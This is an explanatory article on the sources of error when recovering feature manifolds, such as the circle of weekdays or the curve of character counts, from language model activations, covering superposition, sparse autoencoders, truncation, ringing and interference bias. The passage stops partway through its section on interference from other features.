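# Sources of error when recovering feature manifolds from model activations

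## What it means to recover a feature manifold

A feature manifold is the curve or surface along which a neural network represents a concept with many possible values, such as the day of the week, a date or a colour. Recovering it means reconstructing it from numbers recorded inside the network. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute by examining their internals. Researchers don't observe the manifold directly, so they infer it from a finite number of points scattered around it. These points lie in a space that also holds everything else the network represents at that moment.

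### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called an activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. An activation of p numbers is a point in a p-dimensional space, so part of studying what a model represents is studying which points lie near each other and what shapes they form.

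A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the simplest picture, a feature is present or absent, and each one has its own direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation as a sum, f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. A p-dimensional space has room for only p mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can store more than p features by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. In the paper, a toy network trained to squeeze five features into two dimensions stored only the two most important ones when all five were usually active, but stored more than two when the features were rarely active.

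Features whose directions are not orthogonal interfere with each other. If the cosine of the angle between two directions is 0.1, a feature of strength 5 along one adds 0.5 to any reading along the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which two rarely active features share a single dimension. A decoder with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, but every purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. Many tools for recovering manifolds are linear until the curve-fitting begins, so interference may affect them more than it affects the network itself.

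### The circle of weekdays

Days of the week don't fit well into the picture of features as either present or absent. A model could use seven unrelated directions to store which day a text mentions, but those directions wouldn't capture that Tuesday is next to Wednesday or Sunday next to Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that in GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI model) and the open model Mistral 7B, representations of the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle.

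They found it with a general search, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation x it computes a list of strengths a = ReLU(Ex), where E is a learned matrix, and rebuilds x as Da, where the columns of D are the dictionary directions. Training minimises, over many activations,

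‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₀

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero strengths, and λ sets the penalty for each one. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty that they can optimise. A latent is one dictionary entry, consisting of a direction and its strength.

Two latents would be enough to span the plane of a circle, but then both would have to be active for nearly every day of the week. Learning many latents that point in similar directions within the plane incurs a smaller penalty. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by the angle between their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the resulting clouds of points. They also scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how hard it was to split each cloud into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. The groups for weekdays, months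 and twentieth-century years all ranked in the top 30. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most, in descending order. The circles appeared in the second and third components. The first held overall intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a ring.

A network may not use a circle that appears in a plot of its activations, so Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circle. They used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then replaced the circular coordinates of the starting day with those of a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation with the other day's. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly,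 about the number expected from guessing.

### The additive model

A formula that extends the sum of directions to features with many values is the starting point for most of what follows. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, states it for one target concept:

x = φ(z) + η(ξ)

Here x is the activation, and z is the feature's value for this input (for example, Wednesday). The function φ assigns a different vector to each value. The feature manifold is φ(Z), the set of these vectors, where Z is the set of all values. Everything else about the input, such as topic, grammar, language and neighbouring words, is ξ, and η(ξ) is what the network adds to the activation because of it. Analysts observe x, and they know z because they wrote or labelled the prompt, but they don't observe φ, η or ξ.

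Averaging gives them a way in. Suppose that z and ξ are independent, so that the rest of the prompt carries no information about the day. Then the mean activation over all inputs with value z is

E[x | z] = φ(z) + η̄

where η̄ is the mean of η(ξ). The unwanted part is the same vector for every day, and the averages trace out the manifold, shifted bodily by a constant. No amount of data can remove the shift, because adding a vector to φ and subtracting it from η leaves x unchanged. That is harmless, since a shift alters no distances. Dependence does more damage. If some days tend to come with some contexts, η̄ becomes E[η(ξ) | z], which changes from day to day, and the averages trace a different curve.

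The plus sign is also an assumption. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, lets the map depend on context, so that a concept has one path for each context. The study also distinguishes the path from what a linear probe can read. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, fitted to predict z. The probe uses only a few directions, so the path can take any shape in the others without changing the probe's accuracy. Decoding the weekday from an activation therefore achieves much less than recovering φ.

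### Order, topology and distance

To judge whether a recovered curve has the right shape, an analyst needs a measure of how far apart the values should be. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) therefore define a feature as a metric space, called the concept space, which consists of a set Z of values and a distance d. The distance is zero only from a value to itself, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third value. If the days of the week are numbered from 0 to 6, the obvious distance is d(i, j) = min(|i − j|, 7 − |i − j|), so Sunday is one step from Monday and Thursday is three steps from Monday. A timeline is an interval, a taxonomy is a set of points with distances measured along a tree, and a present-or-absent feature is a single point. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the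 Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) take a similar idea from cognitive science, citing the finding that people who are wrong about what day it is most often name a neighbouring day.

The weakest form of success is recovering the correct order, meaning that values appear along the recovered curve in the same order as in the concept space. A rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores spacing, can check this.

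Recovering the right topology requires more than recovering the right order. A horseshoe with Monday at one tip and Sunday at the other has the days in order, but it is not a loop. The topology is right if the concept space and the manifold are homeomorphic, meaning there is a continuous one-to-one match between them whose inverse is also continuous. Such a match preserves loops, branches and connectedness. Modell and colleagues note that the inverse is automatically continuous when the concept space is closed and bounded, so a continuous φ that never sends two values to the same vector is a homeomorphism. If the concept space consists of exactly seven points, one for each weekday, any seven distinct activations are homeomorphic to it, regardless of how they are arranged. "The weekdays form a loop" is therefore a topological claim only if the days are points on a continuous cycle.

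The strongest grade of recovery is isometry, which preserves distances exactly. Units in activation space are arbitrary, so the realistic goal is a scaled isometry, which preserves distances up to one constant factor. The relevant distance is usually geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold.

Modell and colleagues show that a scaled isometry follows if every φ(z) has length one and, for nearby values z and z′, the cosine of the angle between φ(z) and φ(z′) equals g(d(z, z′)²), where g is smooth and decreasing at zero. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice the cosine. Since g(0) = 1, this is roughly −2g′(0)·d² when d is small, so a short step on the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times the matching step in the concept space. Long paths are sums of short steps, so the same factor applies to their lengths. The condition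 is demanding mainly because the same g must hold everywhere along the concept.

A loop of string with seven beads, one for each day of the week, illustrates the difference between the grades. If neighboring beads are 2 cm apart, distances along the string are proportional to days however the string is bent, even if pinching the loop brings Monday very close to Thursday in a straight line. If the string is elastic and the gaps from Friday to Saturday, Saturday to Sunday and Sunday to Monday are each stretched to 4 cm, the days still run in calendar order around one closed loop, but distances along it are no longer proportional to days. Monday to Wednesday is 4 cm and Friday to Sunday is 8 cm, though both are two days. The shortest route between two days can also change. Friday to Monday takes three days through the weekend and four days back through Thursday, Wednesday and Tuesday, but the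 first route is now 12 cm and the second is only 8 cm.

Real representations bend in ways that a flat plot conceals. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's weekdays and months in three dimensions, the apparent circles turned out to weave through the third. Take as a model the loop

φ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, ½ cos 2θ)

Viewed from above, the curve (cos θ, sin θ, ½ cos 2θ) is a perfect circle with even spacing. But its length per unit of θ is √(1 + sin² 2θ), which varies between 1 and about 1.41, so equal steps in θ are unequal steps on the manifold. Adding a fourth coordinate, ½ sin 2θ, makes the length per unit √2 everywhere, so the map from θ to the manifold is again a scaled isometry. Bending alone is therefore not distortion, and an analyst who keeps only three of the four dimensions will see a distortion that the model does not have.

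Bending the circle into extra dimensions also gives later layers access to finer functions of the day. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the geometry of such an embedding determines which functions of the underlying space a linear readout can compute. A linear readout from a flat circle can produce only single waves of the form a cos θ + b sin θ + c.

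### The usual procedure

Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday experiment on Llama 3.1 8B is a good example of how researchers recover a feature manifold. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reused its main steps.

The analyst first chooses prompts, which determine which values of z appear and in which contexts ξ. Wurgaft and colleagues used 49 prompts that asked what day is k days after a given day, with seven starting days and k from one to seven. This design is balanced because each answer arises once from every starting day and once with every k. Their months task is not balanced, because it has twelve starting months but still only seven increments. The answer December, for example, arises from the starting months May to November and never from January. If the activation retains some information about the starting month in a separate circle, this adds a smaller loop,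 turned back by four months, to the averages for each answer. This interference is of the dependent kind, and rerunning the same design with more templates would not remove it.

The next step is to record the activations. Wurgaft and colleagues read the activation at the last token in layer 28 because they reasoned that the model would have finished computing the answer by then. The choice of layer determines which φ is under study, so a curve from layer 28 may not resemble one from layer 2. This difference does not make the choice of layer an error in itself.

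The analyst then isolates a subspace in which the feature lives. Wurgaft and colleagues kept the top 64 principal components. Their 49 weekday points span at most 48 dimensions around their mean, so this step cannot have removed any of the variation between those prompts. It does remove some from their larger sets, such as the 909 prompts about ages. A subspace that is too wide leaves other features in the data, and one that is too narrow cuts off part of the manifold, as in the four-dimensional loop above. Other researchers, such as Engels and colleagues, isolate the feature with a group of autoencoder latents, which introduces further error because an autoencoder reconstructs activations only approximately.

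The next step is to average all activations that share a correct answer, such as Wednesday, which gives one centroid for each day. In the weekday task, each centroid is the mean of seven activations. If the contexts vary at random, the scatter in a mean of n activations falls as 1/√n, so a little over a third of it remains at n = 7.

Wurgaft and colleagues joined the centroids with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces. The spline passes exactly through every centroid, so any error in a centroid is also an error in the curve. They ordered the days by the angles of the centroids in the top two principal components, so the correct order is a finding, whereas Gupta and colleagues assumed calendar order when they joined theirs. Both groups chose to close the curve, and both curves are interpolated between centroids. Gupta and colleagues argue that the model has seven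 discrete states there and no continuous ring.

Last, the analyst compares distances. Wurgaft and colleagues cut each path along the curve into 150 short pieces and added up their lengths. They compared the totals with distances along a second curve, fitted to the model's output probabilities for the seven days. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations gave 0.89 and 0.53. The correlations along the curve are high, but even a correlation of 1 would permit a constant offset between the two sets of distances, which a scaled isometry does not. The weekday comparison also included four interpolated points between each pair of centroids, so interpolated points far outnumbered measured ones. The result also depends on which distances the analyst chooses for the concept and for activation space, and either choice can be wrong.

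### Two targets

A recovered curve has two possible targets. One is the concept's geometry in the world, where months form an evenly spaced cycle and years an evenly spaced line. The other is the model's own geometry, φ(Z), whatever its shape. Wurgaft and colleagues compared one part of the model with another, so agreement between the two parts is evidence about the model but doesn't show whether either part matches the calendar.

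*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes how they are causally connected. The world leaves statistical traces in data, and a network with a large but finite number of parameters learns to model that data. Nearby months appear in similar contexts, and the network arranges the months in a cycle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) makes part of this account exact for word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from counts of which words occur near each other. Suppose that the vectors have enough dimensions, and that how often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the interval between them. Then the months form a loop built from paired sine and cosine waves, like the four-dimensional loop above,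 and equal steps in the calendar are equal steps on the loop. The calendar affects the vectors only through the text, and its effect also depends on how many dimensions are available.

Sometimes the model's geometry differs from the world's even in topology. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car climbing out of a valley. The car's positions form a line segment, but the network's curve of positions closes into a loop, because the wall at one end and the goal near the other, which are both visually distinctive, have neighbouring activations. An analyst who recovers that loop has described the model's geometry correctly, even though it doesn't match the world's. The same is true of an analyst who recovers the extra spacing between recent years that Modell and colleagues found in GPT-2.

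Limited capacity and imperfect training data separate the world's geometry from the model's. Interference, autoencoder error, ill-chosen distances, thin samples and interpolation separate the model's geometry from the analyst's estimate. If Δ is any measure of mismatch between two geometries that obeys the triangle rule, then

Δ(world, estimate) ≤ Δ(world, model) + Δ(model, estimate)

Analysts can usually compute only the left-hand side, because they know the calendar and their own curve but not φ. A large mismatch there could come from either term on the right. A small mismatch doesn't guarantee that both terms are small, because two large errors can cancel, for example when a periodic spline closes a curve that is open in the model.

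## Limits of the model's capacity and training data

Some of the mismatch between a recovered curve and the calendar comes from the model itself. The training text may reflect the concept unevenly, and the model may have too few dimensions to store all the structure in the text. These effects are easiest to study in word embeddings, because Karkada and colleagues derived the geometry a given text should produce in them.

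### From co-occurrence to waves

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and Pᵢ the probability of word i alone. If the two words occur independently, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from independence with

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is positive for words that attract each other, negative for words that avoid each other, and always between −2 and 2. Training a simple embedding model such as word2vec is roughly equivalent to choosing word vectors whose inner products match this table as closely as possible.

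An embedding with fewer dimensions than words can't match the table M exactly. The best d-dimensional approximation keeps the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per word, that M only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector kept gives every word one coordinate, which is the word's number in the list scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue.

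Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(k) for months k apart around the year. The 12 × 12 block for the months is then circulant: each row is the row above, shifted one place. Multiplying a list of numbers by such a matrix replaces each month's number with a weighted sum over its neighbours, using the same weights for every month. If the list is a wave with a whole number n of cycles per year, the symmetric sum returns the same wave, multiplied by

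λₙ = Σ C(k) cos(2πnk/12), summed over all twelve months

The eigenvectors are cosine and sine waves for any C. For each n from 1 to 5, there is a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue λₙ, and they give month j the coordinates √(λₙ/6) cos(2πnj/12) and √(λₙ/6) sin(2πnj/12). The months lie on a circle in the n = 1 coordinates, and the pairs with higher n add ripples that bend the loop out of that plane.

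In English Wikipedia, C falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between months, so the eigenvalue λₙ shrinks as n grows. An embedding with few dimensions therefore loses the fastest waves, those with the largest n, first. The embedding also has to represent the rest of the vocabulary. A d-dimensional embedding keeps a seasonal wave only if the wave's eigenvalue is among the d largest for the whole table, which covered 25,000 words. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the derivation to other symmetries, such as those of musical chords and of positions on a sphere, where the weak components drop out in the same way.

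### Twelve months in two, four and six dimensions

Take C(k) = exp(−k/2). Similarity is then 1 for a month with itself, 0.61 for adjacent months and 0.05 for opposite ones. The first eigenvalue that matters is

λ₁ = 1 + 2(0.607 × 0.866 + 0.368 × 0.5 + 0 − 0.135 × 0.5 − 0.082 × 0.866) − 0.050 = 2.09

The next ones are λ₂ = 0.79, λ₃ = 0.49, λ₄ = 0.30, λ₅ = 0.27 and λ₆ = 0.23. The largest of all is λ₀ = 3.88, but it belongs to a constant that gives every month the same coordinate, so it adds nothing to the distances and can be set aside. That leaves eleven dimensions, two for each of the first five waves and one for the sixth. If waves 1 to N survive, with N no more than 5, the squared distance between months k apart is

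⅓ Σ λₙ (1 − cos(2πnk/12)), summed over n = 1 to N

| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Adjacent months | Opposite months | Opposite ÷ adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 0.31 | 1.18 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.47 | 1.18 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 83% | 0.62 | 1.31 | 2.1 |
| 11 (all) | 100% | 0.89 | 1.38 | 1.6 |

With two dimensions, opposite months keep 86% of their full distance but adjacent months keep only 34%. The slow wave separates winter from summer, while most of the separation between January and February comes from the fast waves. Noise too small to make January look like July could therefore still make January look like February.

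Truncation can reverse the order of straight-line distances. The second wave completes two cycles a year, so it has the same value in January and July, and adding it moves January further from May but not from July. In four dimensions, January is 1.20 from May, which is four months away, and 1.18 from July, which is six months away. The reversal does not occur with two, six or eleven dimensions.

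Distances along the loop keep their proportions, unlike straight-line distances. In every row of the table, all twelve steps between adjacent months are equal, so half a year is always six steps. Measured along its length, each truncated loop is still a scaled isometry of the calendar. With perfectly symmetric text, a shortage of dimensions changes resolution and straight-line distances but can't make the steps along the loop unequal, so if an analyst finds unequal steps, something else is contributing.

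The lost waves also limit how accurately a linear probe can decode a position on the calendar or a timeline. The probe has to approximate a straight line with a sum of waves, and its error is the part that the missing high-frequency waves would have supplied. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for a one-dimensional concept, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/r when r dimensions survive. The error for word embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020 followed that prediction.

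### Uneven text and missing text

Real text is only approximately symmetric. In text8, a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia, Storan and colleagues found that the interval between two months explains 87% of the variation in how strongly they co-occur. Some departures from symmetry have clear causes. In Karkada and colleagues' embeddings, the curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles cover. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because the model receives each digit as a separate token.

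How badly does a flaw in the text damage the geometry? Karkada and colleagues tested an extreme case, the loss of every sentence in which two months co-occur. They counted word pairs within 16 words of each other in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. Then they set each month–month entry to the value it would have if the months were independent, so that the whole 12 × 12 block of M became zero. The months' co-occurrences with other words stayed as they were. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, built from the edited table, still placed the months around a circle in the right order. The inner products between the month vectors also came close to the co-occurrences that the researchers had erased. (They left May out when computing the principal components.)

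The information about the months' order came from other words. When the researchers reduced the table to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month block set to zero, the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. With words drawn from the 100 most seasonal, the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of words used.

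The explanation is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that influences many observed ones. Here it is the time of year, t. "Ski" is commoner in text about winter and "beach" in text about summer. Suppose that each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ and occurs at time t with probability

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)), where K measures how much two seasonal profiles overlap. Dependence on the interval alone then holds for every pair of seasonal words, including the months.

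With N seasonal words, the leading seasonal eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N, but erasing the month block changes 144 entries regardless of N. By a standard theorem, an edit can't shift any eigenvalue by more than the edit's largest absolute eigenvalue, which would be 3.88 for the block in the worked example. A related theorem limits how far the eigenvectors can turn, based on the size of the edit relative to the gaps. When N is large, the gaps are much larger than the edit, so the surviving wave-shaped eigenvectors hardly change.

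The embedding's limited dimension provides part of this protection. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the edited table, including its zeros, and the circle would disappear. The truncation that blurs adjacent months also filters out local flaws in the text, but it can't remove a distortion that many words share, which may be why the kinks at the world wars remain.

Too little text is a separate source of error, which Storan and colleagues measured for the night sky. In Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, activations for 188 stars and constellations contain a sphere that matches their true positions with an average cosine of 0.92. Embeddings built from four old stargazing guides, totaling 131,000 tokens, reached 0.55. In simulations that treated the guides' statistics as the truth, 32 to 64 times as much text closed the gap. The additional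 text has to be about the sky, however. Text8 is 130 times as long as the guides, but its co-occurrences had almost no correlation (0.01) with the angles between the objects because it mostly uses their names in other senses.

Language models' knowledge of facts also depends on the amount of text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the subjects and objects of factual relations occurred together in the training data of the open OLMo models and GPT-J. Once the average count for a relation passed a threshold, the model very likely had a good linear representation of it, even early in training. A model may therefore have no well-formed geometry to recover for a concept that its training data rarely mentions.

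### Ringing in the character count

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a strongly compressed curve in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model prose broken into lines of a fixed width, between 15 and 150 characters. To predict the next line break, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in those 150 averages, which lie along a twisting curve in the space of those components.

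A straight line would be a poor way to store a count from 1 to 150, because keeping neighbouring counts distinguishable would require the vector for 150 to be far longer than the vector for 1. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without long vectors, but it has a side effect.

Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 linear classifiers, one to recognise each count. Each classifier responds most strongly at its own count and less at nearby counts, but the response rises again further away. The cosines between the average activations are likewise positive for near neighbours, negative further out, then positive again. The researchers call this pattern ringing, after the ripples that appear around a sharp peak in signal processing.

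Keeping only the top few eigenvectors of a similarity matrix is enough to produce ripples. Gurnee and colleagues began with an ideal similarity matrix for points on a circle, in which each point resembles its close neighbours and is perpendicular to all others. That matrix is circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves. Each point's similarities form a narrow peak because high-frequency waves cancel the low-frequency ones everywhere else. When they kept only the top five eigenvectors, the waves no longer cancelled, and ripples appeared on both sides of the peak. Truncation also caused the reversed distances of May and July in the worked example.

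Their physical model reaches the same result without any built-in waves. It places 100 points in a loop on a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others, and the points move under these forces in a simulation. Attraction holds the points together as a curve, while repulsion spreads the curve over a surface that has little room for it. The curve folds, and distant parts of it end up pointing in partly similar directions. The resulting table of inner products has two rings. In three dimensions the curve resembles the seam of a baseball, much like the shapes Modell and colleagues plotted for colours, dates and years.

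A narrower zone of attraction makes the ringing stronger. Extra dimensions also make it stronger, because they let the curve bend more sharply. Ringing is therefore a sign of packing, but its strength does not directly measure how many dimensions the model lacks.

The same pattern can be read as interference if each count is treated as a separate feature with its own direction. A detector for count 40 then picks up positive or negative contributions from other counts, which appear as ringing when the counts are in order. Unlike interference from unrelated features, these contributions depend on the count itself, so averaging over more prompts can't remove them. The model seems to tolerate them because its attention mechanism passes scores through a softmax, which heavily favours the largest score and leaves the secondary peaks with little effect.

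The curve in Haiku isn't perfectly regular. A given number of waves explains up to 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the shortfall to dilation, meaning that the model represents larger counts more coarsely. Dilation makes the steps along the curve unequal, which the symmetric theory doesn't predict.

### How much room a model has

Activations usually have thousands of dimensions, but the count occupies only six because every other feature needs room too. Estimates of the total room vary enormously. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) calculates how many directions fit into a model if no two may overlap by more than a tolerance ε. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, Guha set ε to 0.0645, the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines between the model's token embeddings. A formula fitted to random vectors then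 gives only about 277 directions, far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens.

Random vectors are a poor guide to how many directions a model can hold, because training can arrange directions much more efficiently. Guha therefore optimised sets of up to 32,000 vectors to make their largest overlap as small as possible and fitted a formula to the results. The formula gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B, which is an extrapolation by a factor of more than a thousand. Guha's simpler formula, d·exp(dε²/1.293), where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the tolerance for overlap, fits the same experiments nearly as well but gives about 2.2 billion. The choice of tolerance matters even more. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha recommends the measure for comparing models and regards the absolute values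 as unreliable.

Counting directions also ignores how many features are active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved bounds for m features of which at most k are active on any input. On the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the features can be read nonlinearly. If each reading must be a weighted sum, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and no scheme can do much better. The k² factor arises because the overlaps between features add up. To keep the total error from k active features below ε, each overlap should be below about ε/k, and making overlaps k times smaller takes roughly k² times as many dimensions.

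Features that are active together are the hardest to fit into shared dimensions, and the character count is active at almost every token. Gurnee and colleagues note that other features can't easily share its subspace. Each extra dimension for the curve would therefore leave less room for them. This is a plausible reason for the model to use only about six dimensions, though nobody has tested it directly.

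### Correlated features and weight decay

Overlap between feature directions can help a model when the features tend to occur together, although the standard picture of superposition treats all overlap as harmful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". When the directions for the two words overlap, the signal for "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas" and improves the reconstruction. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, and a purely linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

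In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues generated twelve features with circular correlations and varied the number of dimensions in a network with a ReLU. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, the circle broke up into pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, because the ReLU can remove the negative interference between the two. With twelve, all the features were perpendicular to one another and no trace of the circle remained.

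Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, which pushes the network towards the circle. A network's squared weights add up to about n if it gives each of n features a direction of about unit length and filters out the interference, but only to m if it projects the features onto a shared space of m dimensions. The difference is large when the bottleneck is tight. In the Wikipedia networks, clusters of related words were clear at 200 dimensions and faint at 800, but weight decay made them clear again at 800.

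Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that strong weight decay reduced superposition in their toy model. The model's features were independent, so the network had no shared structure to exploit and kept its weights small by dropping rare features. The effect of weight decay on a manifold probably depends on how correlated the manifold's values are.

Studies also disagree about what happens as models grow. Adding dimensions restores the missing waves and the full loop in Karkada and colleagues' theory, but eventually destroys the loop in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders. The difference comes from the training goals. Word embeddings are trained to reproduce the table of co-occurrences, which contains the circle, while the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct each word separately, for which perpendicular directions are ideal. A language model has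 neither goal, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether more dimensions would restore or destroy its loop.

### Bounding the error

The most direct check is to compare models of different sizes. Liu and colleagues measured the average squared overlap between output token vectors in four open model families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that it falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. If part of the mismatch between the model's geometry and the calendar also fell as 1/m, measurements at two widths would be enough to estimate the part that doesn't depend on width. For example, if the mismatch were 0.30 at width 2,048 and 0.22 at width 4,096, the estimate for a model of unlimited width would be 2 × 0.22 − 0.30 = 0.14.

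That calculation depends on several assumptions. The 1/m law comes from token vectors, and a manifold in a middle layer may not follow it. Shi and colleagues point out that the theoretical argument for the law assumes the learned directions are evenly spread. Guha also found that many narrower models don't keep their token embeddings nearly perpendicular, so comparing them with models that do would be misleading. Different features can also change arrangement at different model sizes. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged their autoencoder, the months became perpendicular while the Roman numerals were still in an ordered pattern.

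The available evidence from language models is more reassuring. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) fitted several candidate shapes, such as lines and circles, to activations from models of different sizes. The best-fitting shape stayed the same within a model family. This makes it less likely that the topology changes completely with model size, but distances within the same shape can still vary.

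Comparing layers can show whether a distortion persists or fades. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" lies off the circle in every layer when the prompt is only the month's name, but the distortion fades over successive layers when the prompt is "The month of the year is May". The misplacement therefore comes from an ambiguity in the prompt, which context can resolve. Some variation between layers reflects improvement rather than error. In Haiku, the character-count curve bends more sharply over the first few layers, and its ringing grows as the count becomes more precise.

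The third check is a prediction from the training text. An analyst can count co-occurrences, compute the curve they imply and compare it with both the calendar and the model:

Δ(world, model) ≤ Δ(world, text) + Δ(text, model)

The first term on the right measures how uneven the text is and requires no access to the model. For the months in text8, Storan and colleagues compared ideal waves with the first four principal components of the actual embeddings. The average cosine was 0.96, against 0.35 with shuffled labels, so the text accounts for very little distortion here.

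This works less well for the second term. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts the frequencies of the waves and their relative strengths, but usually not their absolute size, because real co-occurrence tables break one of its simplifying assumptions. It also describes a fixed vector for each word, while a language model's activations change from layer to layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that corpus averages can describe much of that change for token centroids, so the method may extend beyond word embeddings. The training text of many commercial models is also not public.

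A model's geometry can also differ from what co-occurrence in its training data predicts because a different geometry helps it do its task. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and a linear probe recovered the positions of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Co-occurrence would have predicted no map, but the network built one because coordinates make the task easy.

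A missing wave is a defect only if the goal is to recover the structure of the calendar. If the goal is to recover the model's own geometry, correcting the truncated loop would introduce an error. Haiku, for example, computes with its compressed curve, including the ripples. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of an activation that lies in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different character count, the model moved its line break accordingly.

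Truncation by the analyst is an error under either target, and in a plot it looks just like truncation by the model. If a model stores the months of the worked example in six dimensions and an analyst keeps only two, the distance between adjacent months falls from 0.62 to 0.31, while the distance between opposite months shrinks by only 10%. Before attributing a missing ripple to the model's limited capacity, the analyst has to check whether the ripple is in the components the plot left out.

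## Interference from other features in the same activation

The recovered curve can be wrong even if the model stores every periodic component of the months and the analyst keeps every dimension, because each activation also encodes the topic, the grammar and anything else the model represents at that token. Some of this interference varies randomly between prompts, and its effect shrinks as the analyst adds prompts. The rest varies with the value under study, so adding prompts doesn't remove it.

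### The bias in an average

In the additive model, the average activation over all inputs that share the value z is

E[x | z] = φ(z) + E[η(ξ) | z]

The second term splits into a constant, E[η], which only shifts the curve, and a remainder, b(z) = E[η | z] − E[η], which can move each point by a different amount. This remainder is the bias. It is zero everywhere if the other features are independent of z, although it is enough for the mean of η to be the same at every z. Analysts can't check this weaker condition directly because they don't observe η.

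Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst recovers a timeline of release years from songs and films. The true timeline is a straight line 6 units long from 1950 to 2020. The model also adds one vector for songs and another for films, and these are 10 units apart in a direction perpendicular to the timeline. If films make up 20% of the works from 1950 and 50% of those from 2020, the average activation for each year shifts in that direction by a total of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units between 1950 and 2020.

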